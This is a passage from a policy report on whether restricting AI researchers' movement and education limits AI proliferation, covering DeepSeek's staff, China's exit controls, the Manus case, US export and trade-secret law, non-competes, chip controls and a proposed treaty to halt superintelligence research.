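Zegart and Johnston use citation counts to challenge the popular account that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced young people. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, not far below the 338 of the median author on OpenAI's o1 model. Times Higher Education, however, describes the team as current students and recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, including Tsinghua and Peking. Both could be true, since a good doctoral student in a popular field can collect several hundred citations before graduating.

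Citations are a weak measure of skill at training models. Someone who labelled data for a famous paper gets as many citations from it as the person who designed the model. Much of the rise in the median citation count from 249 to 681 probably came from DeepSeek's own papers, which other researchers cited heavily in 2025, so it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone became better at training models.

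Merged profiles also help explain why the authors with US affiliations look so accomplished. A profile that combines five people has more papers and citations than a profile of one, and is more likely to include an American institution. Some of these 80 authors may well be exceptional, but a few profiles with tens of thousands of citations can greatly raise the average.

### Growth and departures

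DeepSeek's own author lists are better evidence of how stable the team is, because the company knows who works there. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the model the company released in April, lists 30 of the 31 people in the original Key Team as authors. It marks three of them, Guo Daya, Ruan Chong and Wang Bingxuan, as having left. The one person not listed, Luo Fuli, went to the electronics company Xiaomi, so 27 of the 31 had stayed.

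Ten of the nearly 300 authors in the whole research and engineering group had left, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). That count understates turnover because it omits anyone who, like Luo, left too early to be credited on V4.

Guo reportedly joined ByteDance. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) cites a Chinese report that his pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of his stock options. He and Luo both left DeepSeek for other Chinese companies, so their experience stayed in China. China reportedly restricts foreign travel by some DeepSeek staff.

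DeepSeek is also hiring quickly. The V4 report credits 50 researchers and engineers whose given names begin with the letters A to H. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li et al., 2026), published five months later, lists 83 for the same letters, 39 of them new. Some of the new people may be interns or may have worked on other projects before. If the rest of the alphabet is similar, DeepSeek's credited technical team grew by about two-thirds in those five months. Liang has spoken of the benefits of hiring students from Chinese universities, and a country that supplies recruits at this rate is hard to slow down by refusing a few thousand visas a year.

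### Moonshot and the value of a few returnees

Moonshot AI, which Yang Zhilin founded in 2023, is the best evidence that foreign training still matters to China. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, Yang was a lead author of Transformer-XL, a method that lets a language model use much longer passages of text, and of XLNet, an early rival to Google's language models. Sheehan and Zhuang note that he wrote widely cited papers there with some of the most influential people in the field. Wu Yuxin, one of his co-founders, also studied at Carnegie Mellon, then worked at Facebook and Google.

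A rough comparison with other Chinese companies suggests that this background is useful but not essential. Liang studied only in China. Tang Jie, who taught Yang at Tsinghua and later co-founded Zhipu, took his doctorate at Tsinghua. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek's model is about level with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 on public tests of multi-step tasks. If a founder's foreign training gave a company a large and lasting advantage, Moonshot should be well ahead of the other two. The comparison covers only three companies, and DeepSeek ran the tests.

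The three companies also learn from one another, so a returnee's contribution may show up in a rival's results. In 2024 an American researcher introduced a training method called Muon for small models. Moonshot's staff worked out how to use it for large language models and published the details in 2025. DeepSeek then adopted it for V4, and says that it made training faster and more stable. Moonshot's founders may therefore have helped the whole Chinese industry. DeepSeek's engineers could benefit from the work of someone who had studied in Pittsburgh without having to study there themselves.

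Returnees from companies may matter more than returnees from universities. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure* reports that ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui, who had worked at Google for 17 years, to lead its basic AI research and report directly to the chief executive. Someone in that position can teach hundreds of people who have never left China what he knows about running a frontier laboratory. To prevent this, a student visa rule would have had to exclude him almost two decades earlier, before anyone was building large language models.

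A few such people probably saved Chinese companies some time, especially in the early years. They are much less likely to be indispensable now that DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and others have each trained several generations of large models. With each generation, more engineers gain the experience that once required a job in California.

### The Emirates, France and India

Three other countries have each tried with a different mix of people.

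| Country | Developer | Where its leaders gained experience | A recent large model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek | Mostly in China | V4-Pro, April 2026 | 1,600 billion |
| France | Mistral | Paris laboratories of Google and Meta | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | 675 billion |
| India | Sarvam | Foreign doctorates, then Indian laboratories | Sarvam-105B, February 2026 | 105 billion |
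| United Arab Emirates | MBZUAI | Universities and companies abroad | K2-V2, December 2025 | 70 billion |

Parameter count is only a rough guide to capability, because the largest models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. But it gives some idea of how much computing power each developer has available.

The United Arab Emirates hired researchers from abroad. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in September 2023, which was then one of the best open-weight models in the world. Some of the main researchers behind Falcon left the same year to start their own company in Paris. Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, recruited its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon. In September 2025 MBZUAI released a reasoning model adapted from one of Alibaba's, though it trained K2-V2 from scratch a few months later.

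In 2026 the Emirates are a leading site for data centres but have no model near the frontier. They have money and energy, and can buy advanced American chips if Washington grants a licence, but they have few experienced model builders of their own, and those they hire from abroad can easily leave. The country may still become a serious developer if MBZUAI's graduates stay and find large projects to work on.

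Foreign companies had effectively given some French researchers frontier experience at home. Arthur Mensch came to Mistral from Google DeepMind's Paris office, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta's, where both had helped to build the first LLaMA model. All three had studied at leading French institutions, so a limit on who may study in the United States would have made little difference to them.

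Mistral released a competitive small model within five months of its founding in 2023. As of 2026, it is the leading developer in the European Union, but its models trail the best American and Chinese ones. The gap is probably due to a shortage of chips and money rather than skill. Mistral trained its Large 3 model on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, while the largest American developers use tens or hundreds of thousands. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, which is a large sum for a European start-up but small compared with what its American rivals spend.

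India has far more AI researchers than the Emirates, although most of its best-known ones work abroad. Google and Microsoft have long had laboratories in India, but the core work on their largest language models happened elsewhere, so their Indian staff had fewer chances to learn how to train one than Meta's staff in Paris did. The founders of the Indian company Sarvam, Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar, have doctorates from Carnegie Mellon and ETH Zurich. Raghavan's predates modern machine learning, but Sarvam still shows that returnees with good degrees do not automatically build a company like Moonshot.

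Money and chips again explain much of the difference. The Indian government's AI programme has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, which covers chips, start-ups, data and training for the whole country. The programme lent Sarvam about 4,000 chips. By 2026 India had models trained from scratch that handle its many languages well, but none as good as the leading Chinese models.

DeepSeek had chips and money as well as skilled researchers. Before Liang founded the company, his hedge fund, High-Flyer, had built large clusters of chips for trading, and it could pay for research without quick returns. The roughly $6 million that DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model covers only the final training run, though some commentators took it to mean that clever people could do without expensive hardware. Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the true compute costs closer to half a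 billion dollars.

### The gap in 2026

The *DeepSeek-V4* report estimates that the company is about three to six months behind the frontier on standard tests of reasoning. V4-Pro scored higher than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, released in late 2025, but slightly lower than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in early 2026. DeepSeek was assessing its own model, but Epoch AI estimates a similar lag of about four months for open models in general.

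The gap varies with the task. V4-Pro was further behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on general knowledge. In DeepSeek's internal tests of work with software tools, V4-Pro did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In 3,170 everyday writing tasks in Chinese, DeepSeek's evaluators preferred V4-Pro 63% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 34% of the time.

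All these figures are for the spring. American companies have since released much stronger models, so the gap has probably not narrowed, although Moonshot and other Chinese developers have also released new ones.

Sheehan and Zhuang consider access to advanced chips a major American advantage, and DeepSeek's training runs suggest how it affects a skilled team. A common rule of thumb estimates the compute for pre-training as

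compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are those a model uses for each token, or short piece of text. DeepSeek's V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V4-Pro, released 16 months later, has 49 billion and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly three times as much compute. At the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Stanford HAI reports for notable models, compute would have risen almost fivefold in that time.

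DeepSeek may have preferred a smaller run, and the formula leaves out post-training, which takes a growing share of compute. But the company has put great effort into saving chips. When processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation for each new token as DeepSeek's previous model, and 10% as much memory for the earlier text. So a lack of skilled engineers does not seem to be holding DeepSeek back. More chips would let the company train larger models and serve more customers, and would probably help it more than several hundred new graduates would.

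China's progress also depends partly on the American frontier. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much the answers helped. If they helped a lot, Chinese developers could use this method to stay within a few months of the American frontier for years, but not to overtake it.

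## Can states stop trained people from taking their knowledge elsewhere?

For years, engineers who left Chinese AI companies for California knew little that American developers didn't. Now that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others are within months of the frontier and can train good models on few chips, the Chinese government restricts where some of these companies' leading staff may travel. The United States and Taiwan also try to keep know-how from leaving, though mostly by limiting what people may learn or whom they may work for.

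Such measures can keep a particular person in place for months and help stop a company from being sold. There is little evidence that they keep know-how in a country for years, and people who expect them have a reason to leave early or stay away.

### China's exit controls

China has long required nuclear scientists, some prominent academics and executives of state-owned companies to get permission before going abroad. It has recently extended these controls to private AI companies. Some of the measures are published law, while others are known only from news reports that cite unnamed sources.

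| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to AI leaders not to visit the United States | Press reports |
| May 2026 | Prior approval for foreign trips by leading staff at private firms | Unnamed sources |
| 1 July 2026 | Limits on sending technical staff abroad in connection with prohibited exports | Published rules |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for people who break export rules | Published regulation |
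| 28 September 2026 | Prior approval for trips by some spouses and children | Unnamed sources |
| 16 October 2026 | Export controls on advanced AI technology | Published draft |

China's 2025 advice was not a ban. Officials worried about data leaks, technology theft and foreign companies poaching staff, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

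By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before any foreign trip. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, adds that officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. Some engineers already had to report their trips but did not necessarily need permission. It is unclear how many people need approval.

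In September the Chinese government began telling some founders and company heads that their families needed approval too, even for short trips, according to Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. This makes it less likely that someone with permission to attend a conference will stay abroad, because a spouse and children may still be in China.

The published regulation is narrower. Premier Li Qiang signed it in July, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has broken rules on exporting technology, or similar rules, in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security.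 The article sets no time limit for such a ban. The authorities must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

Lawyers disagree about how far this power extends. Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, conclude that the authorities cannot stop people leaving solely because of their occupation or employer, and that the regulation creates no new general system of exit approval. In *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), the Japanese trade-control organisation CISTEC reads Article 4 as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of export law. The wording seems to favour Song and Guan, because it requires a violation, but the phrase "or other regulations" gives officials some discretion.

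On either reading, Article 4 does not explain the approval system that Bloomberg describes. That system applies to people who have broken no rule, and to relatives, whom Article 4 does not mention. It probably rests on unpublished government instructions. Timewell (2026) found no detailed rules for implementing Article 4 and no reported use of the power by 6 November.

China's power to impose exit bans could broaden as it controls more technology. Foreign investment rules that took effect in July restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, or giving technical guidance across borders, in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. In October the government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of certain very large or leading models,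 according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). These were still proposals on 20 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), but exporters of the listed technologies already had to register. If the government adopts the controls, an engineer who explains a controlled training method to a foreign employer might break export law and could then face an exit ban.

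The draft exempts open-source technology and research that is already public. DeepSeek could therefore let anyone download its published models while its engineers need permission to travel abroad, even on holiday. This difference makes some sense because the engineers know how to build the next model.

### Manus

The Chinese government's treatment of Manus shows how an exit ban can work in practice. Manus is an AI agent from Butterfly Effect, a company founded in Beijing in 2022. The company launched Manus in March 2025 and moved its headquarters to Singapore that July, according to *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. It cut most of its Chinese staff, kept its core engineers and stopped serving users in China, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to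 leave the country* explains that the company moved partly to avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the company, reportedly for about $2 billion.

In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. On 27 April the agency announced an order to undo the sale.

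Meta complied. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that Tencent and other earlier investors had raised the money to buy Meta's shares. Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September.

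The exit bans were temporary. In August, RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that China planned to lift them. Xiao was in Singapore for a product launch on 28 September, so his ban lasted less than seven months. Lianhe Zaobao's sources said both men were free to travel by 8 October. That day, Manus announced it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, twice Meta's reported price. Chinese investors now have the leading stake, and all 17 jobs the company advertised were in Beijing.

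China got what it wanted, but it is hard to say how much the exit bans contributed. Meta had its own reasons to obey the order, since Chinese advertisers pay it billions of dollars a year. The bans also could work only because the founders went to the meeting, and the next founder in Singapore invited to one may decline.

Undoing a sale returns shares and data, but Meta's engineers will keep anything they learned from their Manus colleagues in the meantime. Manus may have had little frontier know-how to share, because it has no large model of its own. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Lianhe Zaobao that the company's value lies in making better use of existing models. The case is therefore weak evidence that a state can retain people who know how to train a frontier model.

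The October draft would give China a simpler way to stop such a sale. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reads the draft as requiring a company to get an export licence before transferring control of listed Chinese technology to a foreign owner, even if the company has moved its registration abroad.

### Early departures and missing returnees

An exit ban is the surest way to stop someone from joining a foreign laboratory, but that person can still advise one by phone and may have taught many colleagues who are free to leave.

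The greater weakness is that officials can only list people whose importance they recognise. The Straits Times notes that ambitious engineers may now have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. According to Hindustan Times, some founders already give up Chinese subsidies and arrive in Singapore with little more than an idea, so that they can build their companies abroad from the start. Others start companies with partners who are not Chinese citizens. These examples do not show whether the controls have increased early departures.

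Exit controls may also discourage people from returning. Suppose they stop 25 leading researchers from emigrating each year, and 200 Chinese researchers would normally return from abroad in that time. If 25 of those 200 stay away for fear of being unable to leave again, China loses as many people as it keeps. It could still benefit if the 25 it keeps are much better than the typical returnee, but that benefit would shrink if students also left early.

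Exit controls also hurt companies, because an engineer who cannot travel can do little for a customer in Brazil or a new office in Singapore. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) quotes the economist Alicia García-Herrero, who expects limits on skilled workers to do more damage than China's tighter limits on moving money abroad.

In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a researcher at a Singaporean institute, suggests that elite AI researchers and founders may still find ways to move, while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says. China's approval list targets the elite group, so the two trends together could reduce movement at every level.

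The Chinese government publishes no figures on the trips it refuses. Conference data from 2025 are too early to show an effect, and later data will also reflect American visa policy, which may keep some of the same people in China.

### What foreigners may learn in the United States

American law lets almost everyone leave, so the United States tries to control what foreigners learn before they go. Its main tool is the deemed-export rule. If a chip company needs a licence to send a design to China, it generally also needs one to show the design to a Chinese engineer in Texas, and even discussing the design with the engineer can require a licence. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or people with asylum.

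US export controls exempt ordinary university courses and fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics that scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national-security reasons. The research exemption goes back to a 1985 directive from President Reagan, which held that the government should classify research if it wanted to control it and otherwise leave it open. A Chinese doctoral student who gets a visa can therefore usually join an open project on AI training methods.

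Frontier companies publish much less than universities, so a large part of what their staff know would not qualify for the exemption. But a licence is needed only if the technology is on a control list, and most methods for training AI models are not. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the list, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May.

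The Commerce Department also exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirements when it restricted exports of AI chip technology to China in 2022 and 2023. Older controls on chip technology still applied. American chip companies employ many Chinese engineers, and a stricter rule would have stopped some of them from doing their jobs.

Enforcement depends on employers, who must know which information is controlled, who may see it and what their staff share in casual conversation. A foreigner who obtains permanent residence can see all of it and still go home ten years later. Some employers may also be too cautious. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs by wrongly claiming that export law prevented it from hiring them. The department dropped the case in 2025. Little public evidence shows how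 much know-how the rule has kept from leaving, because nobody can observe what employees would have learned without it.

### Americans in China's chip industry

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department took a more direct approach by requiring "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, as well as anyone in the United States. A US citizen who ran a production line in Wuhan could therefore break American law by continuing to work there without a licence.

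There is no complete public count of the Americans who left China's chip industry, but the documented effects were smaller than a widely shared social media claim that all of them had resigned overnight. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, but that is the number who might be affected, not the number who left. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. American equipment companies withdrew engineers from the Chinese memory maker YMTC, and the Financial Times reported that YMTC had asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave.

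People could get around the rule by changing nationality. Gerald Yin, who worked in Silicon Valley before founding the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, had given up his American citizenship and become a Chinese citizen by 2025, according to the company's annual report. The rule also didn't cover Taiwanese, Japanese or South Korean engineers who had no American citizenship or residence. Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer who had moved from TSMC to Samsung and then to SMIC, stayed at SMIC.

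In August 2023 the Chinese technology company Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, so the departures had evidently not stopped production. But SMIC had developed much of this technology before the rule, and might have advanced faster with more American help. The United States also restricted equipment on the same day as the rule, so it is hard to tell whether a later delay came from a shortage of staff or of equipment.

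The rule disrupted companies that the United States did not want to hurt. In 2023 the Commerce Department exempted most Americans working for companies based in the United States or allied countries, so ASML could use its American staff again. The rule now mainly affects Americans employed by Chinese companies, a group likely to shrink as fewer Americans accept such jobs.

### Trade secrets and Linwei Ding

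States can prosecute people who steal trade secrets while leaving them free to travel and change jobs. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Starting in May 2022, he copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of those chips into one system. He pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account.

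Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up had offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and he founded another company in Shanghai. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them while intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison, and each espionage count up to 15.

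The verdict may deter others, but Google did not notice the copying for more than a year. Ding could have passed on any of the files before his arrest in March 2024. There is no public evidence that either Chinese company used them to build a large AI system, which would also have required skilled people and many chips.

Trade-secret law also protects only information that has value because its owner keeps it secret. A list of 45 failed experiments can be a trade secret even if an employee has memorised it, but the ability to recognise a failing training run is usually part of an engineer's general skill, which he may take to any employer. The law therefore protects explicit knowledge much better than tacit knowledge.

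Companies can also sue, which is often quicker. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of taking confidential files before starting a job at OpenAI. Within days a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order is useful only if the court has jurisdiction over the new employer, so an American court can do little to stop an engineer from taking a job in Shenzhen.

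Nobody can count the thefts that prosecution deters, but the harm from prosecuting too broadly is easier to see in the departures of scientists of Chinese descent after the China Initiative began.

### Taiwan's chip engineers

Taiwan limits recruiting, travel and the use of secrets, but it acted after many engineers had already left. In 2019 a Taiwanese magazine estimated that more than 3,000 had moved to Chinese chip companies, which offered some of them two or three times their old pay.

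Chinese companies need the Taiwanese government's permission to do business on the island, including recruiting. In 2021 the labour ministry told job sites and recruitment agencies to remove advertisements for jobs in China, especially in the chip industry. A 2022 law made stealing "national core key technologies" for a foreign power a crime punishable by up to 12 years in prison. The government's list of these technologies includes processes for making chips at 14 nanometres and below.

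Another 2022 amendment requires people who work on core technologies with substantial government funding to get approval before travelling to mainland China. The requirement can continue for three years after they leave the job. Engineers on purely private projects generally don't need permission, so the rule covers far fewer people than a ban on visits by chip engineers would. Such a ban would be awkward for Taiwanese companies like TSMC, whose factory in Nanjing needs Taiwanese staff.

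Chinese companies can evade the recruitment rules by hiding who they are. In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa to set up a Taiwanese subsidiary and hire engineers. They were examining 11 Chinese companies at the time and had opened about 100 such cases since late 2020. Taiwan is actively enforcing its rules, but the number of cases doesn't measure whether fewer engineers left, and a rise could mean more poaching, better detection or both.

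Know-how can also leave for friendly countries. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees over secrets about its 2-nanometre process. One had moved to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier, and allegedly got the information from former colleagues. Rules focused on travel to China would not have prevented this.

### Non-compete clauses and paid notice

Companies also restrict their staff by contract. A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for a set period after leaving. During a long notice period, often called garden leave, the employee stops work but stays on the payroll and cannot start elsewhere. In 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind in London used non-competes of six months for some staff and up to a year for some senior researchers. The company said it applied them selectively.

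A year of gardening leave can greatly reduce the value of what someone knows about a rival's current work. As a hypothetical example, if that value halved every six months, a quarter would remain after a year. Tacit skill ages more slowly, so a researcher who can rescue a failing training run will still be very useful when the leave ends.

California refuses to enforce almost all non-competes, under a rule that dates from 1872. An AI researcher in San Francisco can resign and immediately join a rival, as long as she takes no trade secrets. The founders of Anthropic were able to leave OpenAI and start a competitor without waiting. Since 2024 California has also declared non-competes void even if an employee signed them in another state, though courts elsewhere may disagree. That year the US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide, but a court in Texas blocked the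 ban and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

China allows non-compete clauses of up to two years for senior staff and others who know company secrets, if the employer pays them during that time. These clauses can slow the spread of know-how between Chinese companies, but a Chinese court has little power over a researcher who has already moved to California. Courts can also be slow. Taiwan's Supreme Court barred Liang from working for Samsung four years after he had joined.

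Non-competes do reduce moves between employers, at least within one state. The evidence for this is better than for any government control, because some US states have changed their laws while others have not. Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, and Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) found that these workers' job mobility then rose by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. Michigan began to allow non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that its inventors then changed employers less often than inventors in comparable states, and that those with narrow technical specialities became especially unlikely to move.

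But Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) also found that Michigan's inventors became more likely to move to states that did not enforce non-competes. The effect was strongest for the most productive inventors, whom employers most wanted to keep. An AI researcher who wants to leave China or Taiwan faces far greater obstacles than an inventor who moves from Detroit to San Jose, so fewer may go. Researchers with the best offers abroad are still the most likely to leave before anyone puts them on a list.

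## Should AI non-proliferation policy act on people?

The best-known proposals for limiting dangerous AI would restrict chips, recruit foreign researchers, ban certain research by treaty, or accept that capabilities will spread and prepare for it. None of them depends on refusing students or stopping researchers from leaving.

### Control chips instead

Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the finished model, on four properties that make an input easier to control. These are detectability (inspectors can find the input), excludability (its holder can keep others from using it), quantifiability (officials can measure it) and supply chain concentration (few suppliers make it).

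| Test | Compute | Trained people | Algorithms | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Medium | Medium | High |

A large training run needs thousands of chips, in a data centre that can cover several football fields. Someone could hide such a data centre underground or inside a factory, and inspectors who found it would still have to learn what its chips were doing. Researchers are fairly easy to find while they publish, but many become hard to find when they join a closed laboratory.

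Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and a chip in use for one job cannot do another. A researcher's time is limited in the same way, but she can teach ten colleagues what she knows without losing any of that knowledge, and no state can take it back.

Inspectors can also count chips and look up each one's operations per second, whereas a headcount of researchers is a poor measure of what they can do. The greatest difference is that advanced chips have far fewer suppliers. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, while Tsinghua, the largest source of leading AI researchers, accounts for 4% of them.

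Unlike chips, researchers can refuse to take part. Sastry and colleagues point out that Google gave up Project Maven, a US defence contract, after its employees protested. A government that treats researchers only as something to ration may lose the help of people who share its concerns.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also emphasizes chips. Helen Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the paper's non-proliferation plan targets terrorists and other malicious actors. These actors could do harm with a copied model, without building their own. The plan covers chips, weights and safeguards but not the training of researchers, though guarding weights would presumably mean vetting the employees who can access them. For rival great powers, the paper proposes deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any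 rival's bid for AI dominance. Barring Chinese graduate students would do very little to keep AI from malicious actors or to deter rival states.

Relying on chip limits is a problem because researchers keep finding ways to need fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. A small team with a small cluster can therefore improve methods that others then use, and a limit on chips gives such a team more reason to try.

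AI Frontiers adds that smugglers have reportedly taken advanced chips to China on a large scale, and that Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. On this view, export controls can delay the spread of a technology but cannot prevent it. Toner made a related criticism in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. She thinks the strongest case was always for restricting chipmaking equipment, because this would slow China's own production, but that the United States gradually shifted its focus to the chips themselves and enforced the equipment controls poorly.

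These are good reasons to doubt that chip controls can keep a given capability from spreading for long, but weaker reasons to doubt that they slow a rival at the frontier, where even DeepSeek's skilled engineers seem to be short of chips.

### Recruit researchers instead of refusing them

A country can also try to stay ahead by attracting the best researchers and persuading them to settle. Toner told Wiblin that when CSET, the research centre she leads, began studying the subject in 2019, the usual view in Washington was that skilled immigration helped the economy but harmed security. The fear was that immigrants might leak or steal information, or take their education home.

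CSET's early work also set out the security benefits. Immigrants make up at least 30% to 40% of the skilled people in American high technology, and well over half by some measures. The United States has far fewer people than China or India, so it cannot match their supply of domestic graduates. Toner calls its ability to draw talent from everywhere a "huge asymmetric advantage". She counts the Trump administration's deterrence of skilled immigrants and its cuts to science funding among the policies most damaging to American competitiveness.

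Recruiting a rival country's students and refusing them have opposite effects on the gap between the two countries. In an invented example, the host and its rival each have 1,000 researchers, and 100 of the rival's students apply to the host's universities.

| Host's policy | Host's researchers | Rival's researchers | Host's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits all 100, and 80 stay | 1,080 | 1,020 | 60 |
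| Admits all 100, and 90 stay | 1,090 | 1,010 | 80 |
| Refuses all 100, and 70 qualify at home | 1,000 | 1,070 | −70 |

Each graduate who stays instead of going home widens the lead by two, because the host gains one researcher and the rival loses one. A permanent residence permit may therefore widen the host's lead more than a visa refusal, and the host can grant it without other countries' cooperation. But in this example, all researchers count equally, and the 10 or 20 who return might include someone like Yang Zhilin.

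Companies that recruit worldwide also have more employees who could leak, because some may return home and some face pressure from a foreign government. But a company that hired only citizens would still have to keep out hackers, and Toner told Wiblin that the United States is not on track to stop China from stealing its most advanced models. If that is right, better security matters more than restricting who companies hire, and a lead built on talent may not last without better security.

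A more basic difficulty is that recruitment speeds up the leader. People who mainly worry about a rival getting ahead will welcome this, but people who fear the technology itself will not. If extra researchers bring a dangerous capability forward by six months, and open-weight models still follow the frontier four months later, everyone else also gets the capability six months sooner.

Supporters can answer that a larger lead gives the leader more time to be careful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. But the leader has to choose to be careful, and a company that recruits to win may well use its lead to go faster.

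### Ban dangerous research by agreement

The Berkeley-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to halt the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI researchers, presents a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The halt would last until developers can build such systems safely, which could take decades.

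The draft prohibits any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones are unrestricted. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train, almost ten times the limit. The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

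A limit on chips would not stay effective for long if algorithms kept improving. Suppose that better methods tripled what developers could achieve with the same compute each year. After a little more than four years, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would match what a run a hundred times larger achieves today. Scher and colleagues therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Research on training methods that spread the work over many sites could fall into the second group, because inspectors look for large clusters.

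Scher, who helped draft the treaty, says that under it governments would ban some research and allow other research only under monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep offering their existing models, but their staff would have to stop trying to build more capable ones, and people who broke the rules might go to prison. Estimates of how many people the restrictions would affect range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable.

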